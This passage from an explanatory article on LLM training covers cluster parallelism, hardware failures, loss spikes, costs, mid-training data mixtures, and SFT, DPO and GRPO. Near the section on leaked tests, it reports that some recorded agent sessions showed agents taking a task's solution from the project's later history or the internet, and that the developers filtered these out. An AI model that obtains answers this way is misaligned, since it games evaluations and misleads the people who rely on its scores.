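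These are small models, and the gains may shrink at full size. The kind of rewriting also matters. When the Olmo team tested five sets of rewritten web text from NVIDIA in short mid-training runs, the question-and-answer set helped, but the other four did worse than natural text. The team used only natural text for pre-training and added rewritten text later. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data* (2026) tries to replace such trial and error with controlled comparisons of the prompt, the rewriting model and the source pages. Its best combination produced FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

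Developers are much warier of machine-written text that they did not commission. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the largest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes filters that remove mass-produced and templated pages to avoid model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose variety.

### Spreading one model over thousands of chips

A frontier model is too large to train on one chip. The biggest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, to hold the parameter, its gradient (how changing the parameter would affect the loss) and the training algorithm's running averages. That comes to about 6.5 terabytes, while each of Meta's H100 chips had 80 gigabytes.

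According to aarnphm's notes on the Llama 3 report, Meta's solution was to split the arithmetic of each layer among 8 chips and divide the 126 layers among 16 such groups. One copy of the model therefore occupied 128 chips, and Meta ran 128 copies side by side, on 16,384 chips in all. At each step, every copy processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, for a total of about 16 million tokens across all copies. The copies then combined their gradients and all made the same change to their parameters.

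The distance between chips determines which job each one does. Chips that share a layer have to exchange results constantly, whereas whole copies of the model only need to exchange gradients at the end of a step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. A message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, so Meta keeps each copy inside one building and sends only gradients between buildings.

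Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by placing different experts (the parallel sub-networks) on different chips. The Trinity Large team trained on 2,048 NVIDIA B300 chips. It spread the experts over the eight chips of a server and the model's parameters over groups of 128 chips.

### What operators watch

Operators watch the loss, which should fall along the curve predicted from the small runs. They also watch the gradient norm, which measures how strongly each batch pushes the model's weights to change. A sudden rise can be an early sign of instability. Throughput, the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, reveals hardware trouble that may not show up in the loss, but it also varies for harmless reasons. Meta found that throughput changed by 1–2% over the day because midday heat slowed the chips, according to a passage of the Llama 3 report quoted by Simon Willison.

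The Trinity Large team set an alarm to go off if no step finished within three minutes, because in the worst case a run stops without any error message.

It is harder to tell how good the model is midway through training. While the learning rate is high, the parameters keep shifting and test scores look worse than they will at the end. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the Olmo team could branch off a short run that lowered the learning rate to zero and test the result. This would have taken too much compute at 32 billion parameters, so the team averaged the parameters of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart and tested the average.

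### When a chip fails

In ordinary training every chip waits for all the others, so one failure stops the whole run. The basic response is to swap in a spare server and restart from the latest checkpoint, losing the work done since then. The operators of LLM360 K2, an open 65-billion-parameter model trained on 480 chips, kept four spare servers for this. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week.

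Larger runs fail far more often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected failures during 54 days of Llama 3 training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* attributes 148 of them to faulty chips, 72 to the chips' main memory and 35 to network switches and cables. *L4* (2025), a study of 428 training failures on another platform, also found that hardware was the most common cause, but most often the hardware at fault there was the network.

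The table compares Llama 3 with two later figures from Salpekar and colleagues. The rates in the first and third rows and the interval in the second were calculated by assuming eight chips per server.

| Meta training job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 3.8 |
| Recurring job | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 2.3 |
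| Largest scale | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 6.4 |

Servers in the 32,000-chip job were more reliable than those used for Llama 3, and the job spent 95–97% of its time training. At 100,000 chips, failures were nearly three times as frequent as cluster size alone would explain.

Recovery also slows down as the cluster grows. Reconnecting 16,000 chips took 17 seconds, while reconnecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds. The first training step after a restart could take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. In total, recovery took up to 10 minutes. A run that fails every 18 minutes and needs 10 minutes to recover trains for only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44% of the time.

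Meta addressed this by letting the healthy copies continue while the damaged one restarts. The returning copy downloads the current parameters from the others during a step and contributes a gradient of zero when the step ends. It then receives the same combined gradient as the rest, so it ends up in the same state. Salpekar and colleagues report that this cut the stoppage to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Their evidence that the method does not harm the model is weaker, because they extrapolated from tests on 256 chips.

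When a run hangs, finding the faulty chip can be hard. Meta's software works out which chips are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the one holding up the rest. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. To find a chip that is merely slow, the software looks for the one that spends the least time exchanging data, since the slowest chip reaches the exchange last and doesn't have to wait for the others.

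The worst hardware faults are silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In the 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to just seven servers, after investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped in value by more than 10 million.

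### When the loss jumps or a bug appears

The loss sometimes spikes even when every chip is working. Operators usually respond with a rollback, which means returning to an earlier checkpoint and training again from there. DeepSeek found that the spikes came back after rollbacks when it trained its V4 models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. Routing, which assigns each token to experts, seemed to make these values worse. One fix was to make the routing decisions with a slightly older version of the parameters, which broke the feedback between routing and the extreme values. This makes training about 20% slower, so DeepSeek's system uses it only after a spike. The system automatically rolls training back a short way, turns the fix on, and later turns it off.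 The other fix was to cap certain internal values throughout training. DeepSeek reports that both fixes worked but says it does not fully understand why.

The first attempts to train Trinity Large also had unstable routing. The team suspected the rule that shares work among the experts, which adjusted each expert's share up or down by a fixed amount at every step, so the shares could never settle. They replaced it with a rule that makes smaller corrections as the balance improves. Sirovatka and colleagues report no loss spikes in the completed run, but they had also changed other parts of the recipe.

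When operators find a software bug, they have to check whether it affected what the model learned. The Trinity team discovered that its tokenizer could take minutes to process documents with very long strings of digits. The corrected version split ordinary numbers the same way, so the team could install it without retraining. The team also worried that long documents were filling too many consecutive batches, so it began mixing documents more thoroughly before the last phase of training. The variation in loss between steps fell by a factor of 2.4, but the data mixture changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much the more thorough mixing contributed.

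### How long a run takes and what it costs

Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 9.5 days on 512 H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, or roughly 980,000 chip-hours. At the normal running speed Ettinger and colleagues report, training on 5.5 trillion tokens should take about 780,000 chip-hours. By that calculation, crashes, restarts and other engineering delays took up about a fifth of the chip time.

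The whole sequence, from the start of pre-training to the evaluation of the first Think model, took about 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. In 2024, DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million for its V3 model, or about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours at the same price. Llama 3 was much larger. Meta used about 21 million chip-hours, worth about $42 million at that price, in the 54 days for which it published failure data. These figures exclude the experiments that came before each run.

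### Choices that are hard to reverse

A model learns a separate set of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If the developer changes the tokenizer afterwards, many of those numbers no longer correspond to the right pieces of text, and the model has to relearn them. The Trinity team had to finalize its tokenizer before its multilingual data was ready. As a result, the tokenizer uses about a third more tokens than Llama 3's for Korean text, although Korean was one of the team's target languages. This makes the model slower and more expensive to use in Korean for as long as it is in service. Many developers avoid the risk by keeping a tokenizer they already have. Olmo 3 uses OLMo 2's, and DeepSeek-V4 uses V3's with a few additions.

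The architecture is similarly fixed. The number of layers, their width and the number of experts determine the shape of every table of parameters in a checkpoint, and all later stages start from that checkpoint. A team that wants a different shape can reuse the parts that fit, as Solar Open 2 did, but must still repeat much of the training.

Developers can make some changes during a run if they plan for them. DeepSeek trained the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model on its first trillion tokens with ordinary attention. When the inputs reached 64,000 tokens in length, DeepSeek briefly trained a component to select earlier tokens, then switched to a version of attention that uses only the selected tokens and needs less compute.

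### Routine work and rare decisions

Much of the daily work is now routine, and software does a growing share of it. Salpekar and colleagues report that automation handled most of the hardware faults in the 32,000-chip job, including finding and removing bad servers. Programs written by engineers also filter the data and remove duplicates largely without supervision. People still have to handle faults that nobody has seen before. When the Trinity team started on newly released chips, early versions of its training software did not fully support them and later versions ran more slowly, so engineers had to search for a version that worked.

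A few decisions come up once or twice per model and affect everything that follows. They include freezing the tokenizer and architecture, choosing what counts as good data, and deciding whether to interrupt a run that looks wrong. The Olmo team also had to decide when to stop training its 32-billion-parameter model, and ended at 5.5 trillion tokens instead of the planned 5.93 trillion.

Pausing a run to investigate costs money even if nothing is wrong. At $2 per chip-hour, a day's pause costs about $49,000 on Olmo 3's 1,024 chips and $4.8 million on 100,000 chips. Continuing with a real fault can cost more, because the team may have to discard all training done since the fault appeared.

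## Mid-training: the stage between the two familiar ones

Pre-training data includes relatively little of the material a developer may care about most, such as worked math problems, whole software projects and very long documents. Mid-training adds more of this material before post-training, though developers disagree about where the stage starts and ends.

### Origin and definitions

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that the term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Technical reports soon applied it to different things, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft used it for the phase in which Phi-3.5 learned more languages and longer inputs, the developers of Yi-Lightning for a controlled shift in the training data, and the Allen Institute for the last part of OLMo 2's training,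 which used a falling learning rate and a new data mixture. The practice is older than the term, since researchers were already using continued pre-training to adapt finished models to a subject by 2020.

Wang and colleagues define mid-training as a stage that needs less compute and data than pre-training but more than post-training, and that changes the data markedly to pursue a specific aim. Tu and colleagues also require that the model keep predicting the next token, that the developer keep some pre-training data in the mixture, and that the learning rate continue from where pre-training left it. They say that in continued pre-training the developer takes none of these precautions and may damage the model's general abilities. The other survey from October 2025, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* by Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), describes mid-training as the stage in which developers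 improve the data, lower the learning rate and lengthen the inputs, often in several phases.

Size is a poor test of what counts as mid-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses the term for training on roughly 105 to 198 million tokens, on the grounds that this is about ten times as much as ordinary fine-tuning and 100 to 1,000 times less than pre-training. But the Qwen3 models in its experiments were pre-trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, by Mo and colleagues' count, which is over 170,000 times as many. Even the final fine-tuning of the largest K2-Horizon model used over 1,600 times as many tokens as *Safety Mid-Training* did. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) applies the term to training other developers' base models on synthetic documents, mixed one to one with text from a published Allen Institute mixture. A few researchers extend the term to include reinforcement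 learning.

### Lowering the learning rate

Annealing means lowering the learning rate, usually towards zero, so that the quirks of each batch no longer pull the parameters around and the loss drops. Mo and colleagues argue that extra web text improves the model little by this point, so developers save their best text for annealing.

Anneals vary widely in length. According to Mo and colleagues, Llama 3's covered the last 40 million tokens of training. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the Allen Institute ran the whole stage four times on differently ordered data, three times for 100 billion tokens and once for 300 billion. It then averaged the resulting parameters. Other developers hold the learning rate steady for most of the stage and lower it only at the end. *Index-Translate* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, describes this schedule, and Wang and colleagues also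 used it.

If pre-training ended at a very low learning rate, the developer has to raise the rate for the model to learn much from the new text. Singhal and colleagues measured how much existing ability this can erode in Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They mid-trained it on 100 billion tokens at several rates and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. At 0.00001 the score barely moved, from 79.7 to 78.8, but early runs at this rate also led to smaller gains after fine-tuning. At 0.00005 the score fell to 61.7. The team accepted that loss for this model because it was prioritising programming agents, but chose 0.00001 for a larger model, where it wanted to protect general abilities.

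### Changing the mixture

NVIDIA's recipe shows how different the new mixture can be. Singhal and colleagues built it to prepare models for work as programming agents.

| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Changes to software projects, with the discussion around them | 40.8% |
| Whole software projects | 20.0% |
| Text replayed from pre-training | 20.0% |
| Recorded sessions of AI agents at work | 10.0% |
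| Other long documents | 5.0% |
| File histories and edits | 3.0% |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% |

The replayed text is meant to keep the model from losing what it already knows. Raising the share of replayed text to 40% brought no clear benefit. LLM-jp-4, a Japanese model family, was trained more cautiously, with half of its 1.26 trillion mid-training tokens drawn from the pre-training mixture (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026).

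Developers decide what goes into the mixture by running trial anneals. They take an existing checkpoint, train it briefly on a candidate mixture while lowering the learning rate, and test the result. This takes far less compute than training a new model for each candidate. In Llama 3's trials, the new dataset made up 30% of the mixture and the usual data made up the rest. For OLMo 2, the Allen Institute ran short anneals on small samples, which it called microanneals, to predict how a mixture would perform in the full stage.

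*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes recent trials of this kind. Before mid-training the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B on 150 billion tokens, its developers tested four data mixtures for 10 billion tokens each. They chose the one with extra code because only it improved every benchmark. Together, the trials used 40 billion tokens, over a quarter as many as the full mid-training run.

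However, testing the model straight after a trial can mislead. Wang and colleagues found that longer mid-training often left ordinary test scores about the same but still improved the model's results after reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's short fine-tuning runs, described earlier, are one way to address this problem, though each run takes considerable compute because it uses 33 billion tokens.

### Extending the input length

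Developers usually pre-train on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation for attention roughly quadruples when the input doubles in length.

Long inputs also contain token positions that were absent from the model's earlier training. Many networks mark a token's position by rotating pairs of internal numbers through angles proportional to that position. If a network was trained on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens, some of the angles for token 32,000 never occurred in its training. One fix, position interpolation, divides every position by a constant. With a constant of four, token 32,000 gets the angles that token 8,000 used to have. Neighbouring tokens then differ by smaller angles than before, so the model needs further training on long documents to adjust.

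Developers generally lengthen the inputs in steps. According to Mo and colleagues, DeepSeek trained V3 on 60 billion tokens with inputs 32,000 tokens long, then on another 60 billion with inputs of 128,000. LLM-jp-4's developers started with 0.84 trillion tokens at an input length of 4,096, the length of a short article, then used 0.21 trillion each at 16,384 and 65,536. They left the rotation settings unchanged.

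NVIDIA mid-trained with a context length of 256,000 tokens because software projects and agent sessions are often that long. On RULER, a test of how well a model retrieves and uses information in long inputs, Lightning scored 62.2 at that length after mid-training alone. A further stage at 1 million tokens raised the score to 79.7. A model that skipped mid-training and went straight to the last stage scored 76.6, though it was also trained on 100 billion fewer tokens.

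### Adding instructions and reasoning

The fourth change is to add material that resembles post-training data, such as questions with answers, worked reasoning and agent sessions. Some of it is post-training data. For example, LLM-jp-4's mid-training corpus includes datasets that NVIDIA published for that purpose. Tu and colleagues report that including as little as 1% instructions in the mixture can reduce the fine-tuning a model needs later.

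Singhal and colleagues measured what agent sessions contribute by mid-training Lightning on 100 billion tokens with and without them. They fine-tuned both versions identically and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. The version with agent sessions scored 63.5%, and the version without them scored 60.5%, barely above the 59.7% of a model that had skipped mid-training. Each score comes from a single run, and the team warns that differences of one or two points may be chance.

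An agent session alternates between the model's actions and the output of the tools it uses, such as error messages and file listings. In an earlier version of the experiment, a model trained to predict both scored 27.5% on the same test, compared with 37.8% when the team counted the loss only on the actions. The team suspects that predicting long, noisy tool output takes capacity away from learning which actions to take.

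The benefit of longer mid-training depended on the test. In the main experiment, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.7% to 64.1% over the first 100 billion tokens, then only to 64.5% by 500 billion. On a version of the test with more programming languages, the score rose from 55.8% to 57.4% and then to 62.8% over the same intervals.

### What the new data helps with, and when

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) studied models small enough to train many times. They used a published design called Pythia, with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained each model on 128 billion tokens. Every model began on ordinary web text. Partway through, the team replaced some of it with code, mathematics, instructions, general-knowledge questions or better web text. They then fine-tuned each model on four small datasets and compared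 it with one pretrained only on the original web text.

The gains were large only when the new text matched the later task and the task was far from ordinary web text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, making code 20% of the mixture lowered the post-fine-tuning loss on Python from 2.17 to 1.89, or about a third more probability on the correct token. Making mathematics 12% of the mixture lowered the loss on mathematics problems from 0.94 to 0.85. Instructions, general-knowledge questions and better web text had almost no effect on any of the four tasks.

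Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical sketch of how mid-training could reduce forgetting. In simplified notation, it is

F ≤ −η Σ (g_old · g_new) + ηL(J₀ − J\*)

F is the rise in loss on web text during fine-tuning, η is the learning rate, and L limits how sharply the web-text loss can curve. The two g's are the gradients of the loss on web text and on the new task. Their product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on the new task also lowers the loss on web text. J₀ is the loss on the new task when fine-tuning starts, and J\* is the lowest it could reach. Mid-training on suitable text lowers J₀, which leaves less loss for fine-tuning to remove and lowers the limit on forgetting.

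This is only an upper limit, so actual forgetting may not follow it. It did in the mathematics experiment, where web-text loss after fine-tuning was 3.02 with mathematics in the mixture and 3.13 without. But models trained on extra code and then fine-tuned to answer science questions forgot slightly more than the comparison models.

Timing mattered as much as the amount. At the two smallest model sizes, the team varied the share of code from 10% to 80% and introduced it at points from 12 to 105 billion tokens into training. A share of 80% gave the best result when it began early, but did much worse than 10% when it began at 105 billion. Models trained on 10% code from 42 billion tokens onwards did better than models trained on 30% from 84 billion, even though they saw only about 9 billion tokens of code, compared with about 13 billion for the later group. The team suggests that models become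 less able to adapt as training goes on. Nobody has repeated this test at frontier scale, and the study used only supervised fine-tuning after mid-training.

### Why some models respond to reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues asked why reinforcement learning improves some base models far more than others. They gave Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B the same training on a set of mathematics problems. Qwen's correct answers gradually grew longer, and its scores rose substantially. Llama typically wrote a final answer, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores hardly improved, and on one test they fell.

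The team suspected that the difference came from the two models' training data. They mid-trained Llama on 20 billion tokens of various mixtures, then repeated the reinforcement learning. One collection of mathematical web pages, MegaMath-Web-Pro, brought large gains, while another, FineMath-4plus, brought marginal gains and did not stop the repetition.

Next the team made worked solutions 10% of the mixture. Short solutions did not help until the team also made 1% of the mixture general instructions. Long solutions, in which the writer checks and revises the reasoning, helped much more but made the later training unstable, with scores dropping suddenly and answers growing uncontrollably long. Adding instructions did not fix this, so the team had to change the reinforcement learning prompt and gradually raise the limit on answer length.

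For the full version, they trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more at a falling rate, in three branches with different kinds of reasoning. After reinforcement learning, these models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size on mathematics. The experiment shows that mid-training can make an unresponsive model respond to reinforcement learning. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so the experiment can't establish whether Qwen became responsive in the same way.

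### Gains that appear only after reinforcement learning

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) is a later, larger study from IBM and its joint laboratory with MIT. It covered seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, each mid-trained on about 27 billion tokens. Average mathematics scores rose by roughly 17 to 41 points. For IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.3, mathematics data alone raised the mathematics average from 9.0 to 36.4 but barely changed the programming average. Adding code raised the programming average from 2.8 to 10.7.

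Science data had a different effect, which the team measured with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The table gives scores for three models with and without science data in the mid-training mixture. The reinforcement learning in the last two columns used only mathematics and programming problems.

| Model | Before mid-training | Mid-trained, no science | Mid-trained, with science | After RL, no science | After RL, with science |
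|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 20.2 | 19.5 | 21.0 | 23.1 | 34.0 |
| Granite 3.3, 8 billion | 22.6 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 35.5 | 52.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 26.9 | 16.0 | 24.1 | 29.1 | 40.9 |

For Llama, adding science data to mid-training seemed to make almost no difference when the model was tested right after that stage, but it raised the score by 11 points after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the mid-trained model would probably have dropped the science data. Adding science problems to reinforcement learning changed the score by at most about 2 points. *PRISM*'s summary puts the benefit of science data at 17 to 28 points, but like-for-like comparisons in its results give 11 to 17.

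Some of these gains may come from learning how to answer rather than from learning more science. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and several of the scores before reinforcement learning are below that. Another model in the study, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, rose from 4.2 to 32.0 after mid-training. Its starting score suggests it was mostly failing to give an answer the grader could read.

Runwal and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to four models that had skipped mid-training. Granite's final scores were about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 in programming and 5 in science than with mid-training. The comparison favored the mid-trained models, which had received extra compute. The team had also chosen the practice problems using the mid-trained Granite, keeping mathematics problems that it solved once in 16 attempts. The models without mid-training would have solved fewer of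 these, and reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem that a model never solves.

### Dividing a fixed budget, and reinforcement learning as mid-training

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on invented arithmetic word problems, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then divided a fixed compute budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and tested the models on problems with up to 20.

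The best way to divide the budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the goal. For problems like those used in training, it was better to put a fifth into reinforcement learning and the rest into mid-training. For harder problems, with 15 to 20 operations, it was better to put most of it into reinforcement learning, and a combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percentage points. Mid-training's examples came with correct worked solutions, an advantage not counted in the budget. Real models are also trained on far more varied text than the models tested here.

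Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute per example. Under the study's formula, one problem with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each takes as much compute as ordinary training on (5/3) × 6 × 2,048, or 20,480 tokens. At that rate, 1.3 million problems would take as much compute as all of *PRISM*'s mid-training.

Some researchers want to bring reinforcement learning into mid-training. In *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), the model reasons before it predicts a token of existing text, and earns a reward when the prediction is right. The text supplies the answers, so nobody has to write problems or graders. *Self-Improving Pretraining* (2026) has the model continue a document and uses a stronger, already post-trained model to judge the quality of the continuation. Both methods generate text during training, which makes them slower than ordinary next-token training on the same documents.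 If they become widely used, a definition of mid-training that requires next-token prediction will no longer fit.

### A separate stage or the end of pre-training?

There is a good case that mid-training is just late pre-training. The model usually learns in the same way, by predicting the next token. Liu and colleagues' main code experiment switched to a new data mixture after 12.6 billion of its 128 billion tokens and kept it until the end. Mid-training therefore took up 90% of the run, although the team's own definition requires it to be shorter than pre-training. They report that it makes up 2% to 20% of total training in released models. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which tests an unusual network design, used 210 billion tokens for pre-training and then 100 billion, nearly a third of the total, for mid-training.

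Judged by how many parameters it changes, mid-training also looks much more like pre-training than like the reinforcement learning that follows it. In Granite, mid-training altered over 90% of the parameters by more than 1%, while reinforcement learning altered about 4%.

To show that a separate mid-training stage is worth having, a study would need to compare it with using the same data and compute elsewhere in training. Liu and colleagues made part of this comparison. Their comparison models, trained on web text for the same number of tokens, did worse on code and mathematics. But their timing results also suggest that code helps more early in training, which is a reason not to save it for a late stage. *PRISM* found the opposite on one 3-billion-parameter model, where mid-training worked best after all other training was complete. Runwal and colleagues concede that the later checkpoint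 may simply have been better to begin with. Singhal and colleagues did not test whether using their 500 billion tokens for longer pre-training or fine-tuning would have worked equally well.

Developers have practical reasons for a separate stage even if the learning is of the same kind. Good specialist text is scarce, and Liu and colleagues had to introduce their mathematics data late to avoid repeating it. Long inputs take too much compute to use throughout pre-training. Developers can also run many mid-training experiments from one pre-trained checkpoint, so they can keep improving mid-training after the expensive pre-training run has finished. Mid-training is therefore a distinct unit of work, though where it starts is largely the developer's choice.

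### Forgetting, over-specialisation and leaked tests

The worst forgetting in *PRISM* was on long inputs. Granite 3.3's score on RULER at 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5 after mid-training on inputs of 8,192 tokens, although the model still did well on short inputs. A developer who tested only mathematics and code would have missed this drop.

The team recovered some of the loss by training for 1,000 more steps on long documents, which brought the score back to 38.4. Averaging the parameters of the original model (15% weight) and the mid-trained one (85%) before the long-document training raised the score slightly more, to 42.2, and kept most of the gain in mathematics. Performance on short inputs also fell. Granite's score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation, dropped from 83.5 to about 78 with every mixture, even though all of them included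 general web text.

Over-specialisation is harder to see because the scores the developer is trying to improve keep rising. When the *PRISM* team extended a smaller Granite model's mid-training on mathematics and code from 10 to 31 billion tokens, its mathematics average rose from 40.2 to 42.4, but its programming average fell from 9.6 to 7.6. Too much synthetic text is also a danger. Tu and colleagues cite experiments with Microsoft's Phi-4 in which training on synthetic data alone made the model invent more facts.

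Agents can also come to depend on the software they trained with. Singhal and colleagues therefore collected sessions from more than ten kinds of agent software. After mid-training and full fine-tuning, Lightning scored higher on SWE-bench Verified with all six agent programs they tried, by 11.6 points on average. They did not train a version on sessions from only one program for comparison, so the benefit of variety remains unproven.

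Leaked test questions are a particular risk at this stage because the mixtures contain many questions and answers, often from the same sources as the tests. Many benchmarks have separate parts for training and testing. The mid-training data in *Closing the Loop* included the training parts of several benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, that the developers also used to evaluate the model. They removed documents that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with any test question. OLMo 2's mid-training data also included the training part of GSM8K.

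This is not cheating, but it changes what the score means, because a model that has practised on thousands of questions in the same style may do better on the test without being better at mathematics in general. *Closing the Loop* gave its comparison models the same mid-training, so that comparison is still fair. It would not be fair to compare its results with those of other developers' models, which may have been trained on different data.

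The agent sessions in NVIDIA's mixture contained a less obvious kind of leak. In some sessions, the agent had found the solution to a programming task in the project's later history or on the internet, and a model trained on those sessions could learn to do the same. The team filtered those sessions out. Runwal and colleagues guarded against leaks in their own results by testing two models on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition published after the models had finished training. Leaked questions cannot explain why both models' scores on it rose during reinforcement learning.

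## Post-training: examples, preferences and reinforcement learning

Post-training trains the base model to answer users and carry out tasks. Most developers start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Many then use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finish with reinforcement learning (RL). RL on checkable answers began mainly with mathematics and has since spread to environments where the model uses tools over many steps.

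Ettinger and colleagues published scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think after each step. The last column is for Olmo 3.1 Think, which the team made by continuing the RL run.

| Test | After SFT | After preference training | After 750 RL steps | After 2,300 RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
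| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Chat, judged by a model (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The model already had most of its mathematical ability after fine-tuning. Preference training helped most with chat and programming, and RL helped most with following precise instructions, for which the team had included about 30,000 practice prompts.

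### Learning from examples

The Olmo team used about 2.25 million examples for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the prompts came from public collections. The answers came from existing reasoning models, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. When a program could check the answers, the team generally kept only the correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning works like pre-training, by lowering the model's loss on the next token.

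To choose the mixture, the team trained models on 100,000 reasoning examples plus up to 100,000 from one other source. Adding one set of prompts with precise instructions raised the score on an instruction-following test from 35.7 to 70.4, but a programming score fell from 35.4 to 25.0.

When the team fine-tuned the finished SFT model further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, its performance got worse. The same answers helped when each was paired with another answer for comparison.

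### Learning from comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that needs neither RL nor a separate reward model like InstructGPT's. For each pair of answers to a prompt, training lowers this loss:

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ is the worse one. π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

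Suppose β is 1. At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes ln 4. Then, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains where the formula comes from. If a developer uses RL to maximise a reward r while penalising drift from the starting model, the optimal model has a known form, π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Z is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the developer compares the rewards of two answers. The developer can therefore use the model's own probabilities in place of a separate reward model.

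The Olmo team built its preference data from model answers instead of asking people for preferences. For each of 200,000 prompts, it took the better answer from Qwen3 32B and the worse one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues argue that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. They also found that preference training has to stop early to work well, so they tuned the number of pairs as carefully as the learning rate.

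### The group-based RL update

Demonstrations and comparisons both need answers written by someone or something else, but in reinforcement learning the model writes its own. The most widely described method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. GRPO has the model attempt the same prompt several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model would do on each prompt.

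*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) gives the objective without its last term, which appears in *Part I* (2025), a study of RL techniques for reasoning. Training raises the average of this quantity over all prompts:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ ) − β·KL

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

G is the number of attempts, oᵢ is attempt i, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens and rᵢ is its reward. Aᵢ, the advantage, measures how much better or worse the attempt did than the rest of its group. ρᵢₜ is the probability the updated model gives token t of attempt i, divided by the probability the model gave it when writing the attempt. The KL term penalises the model for drifting from a fixed reference model, usually the one RL started from.

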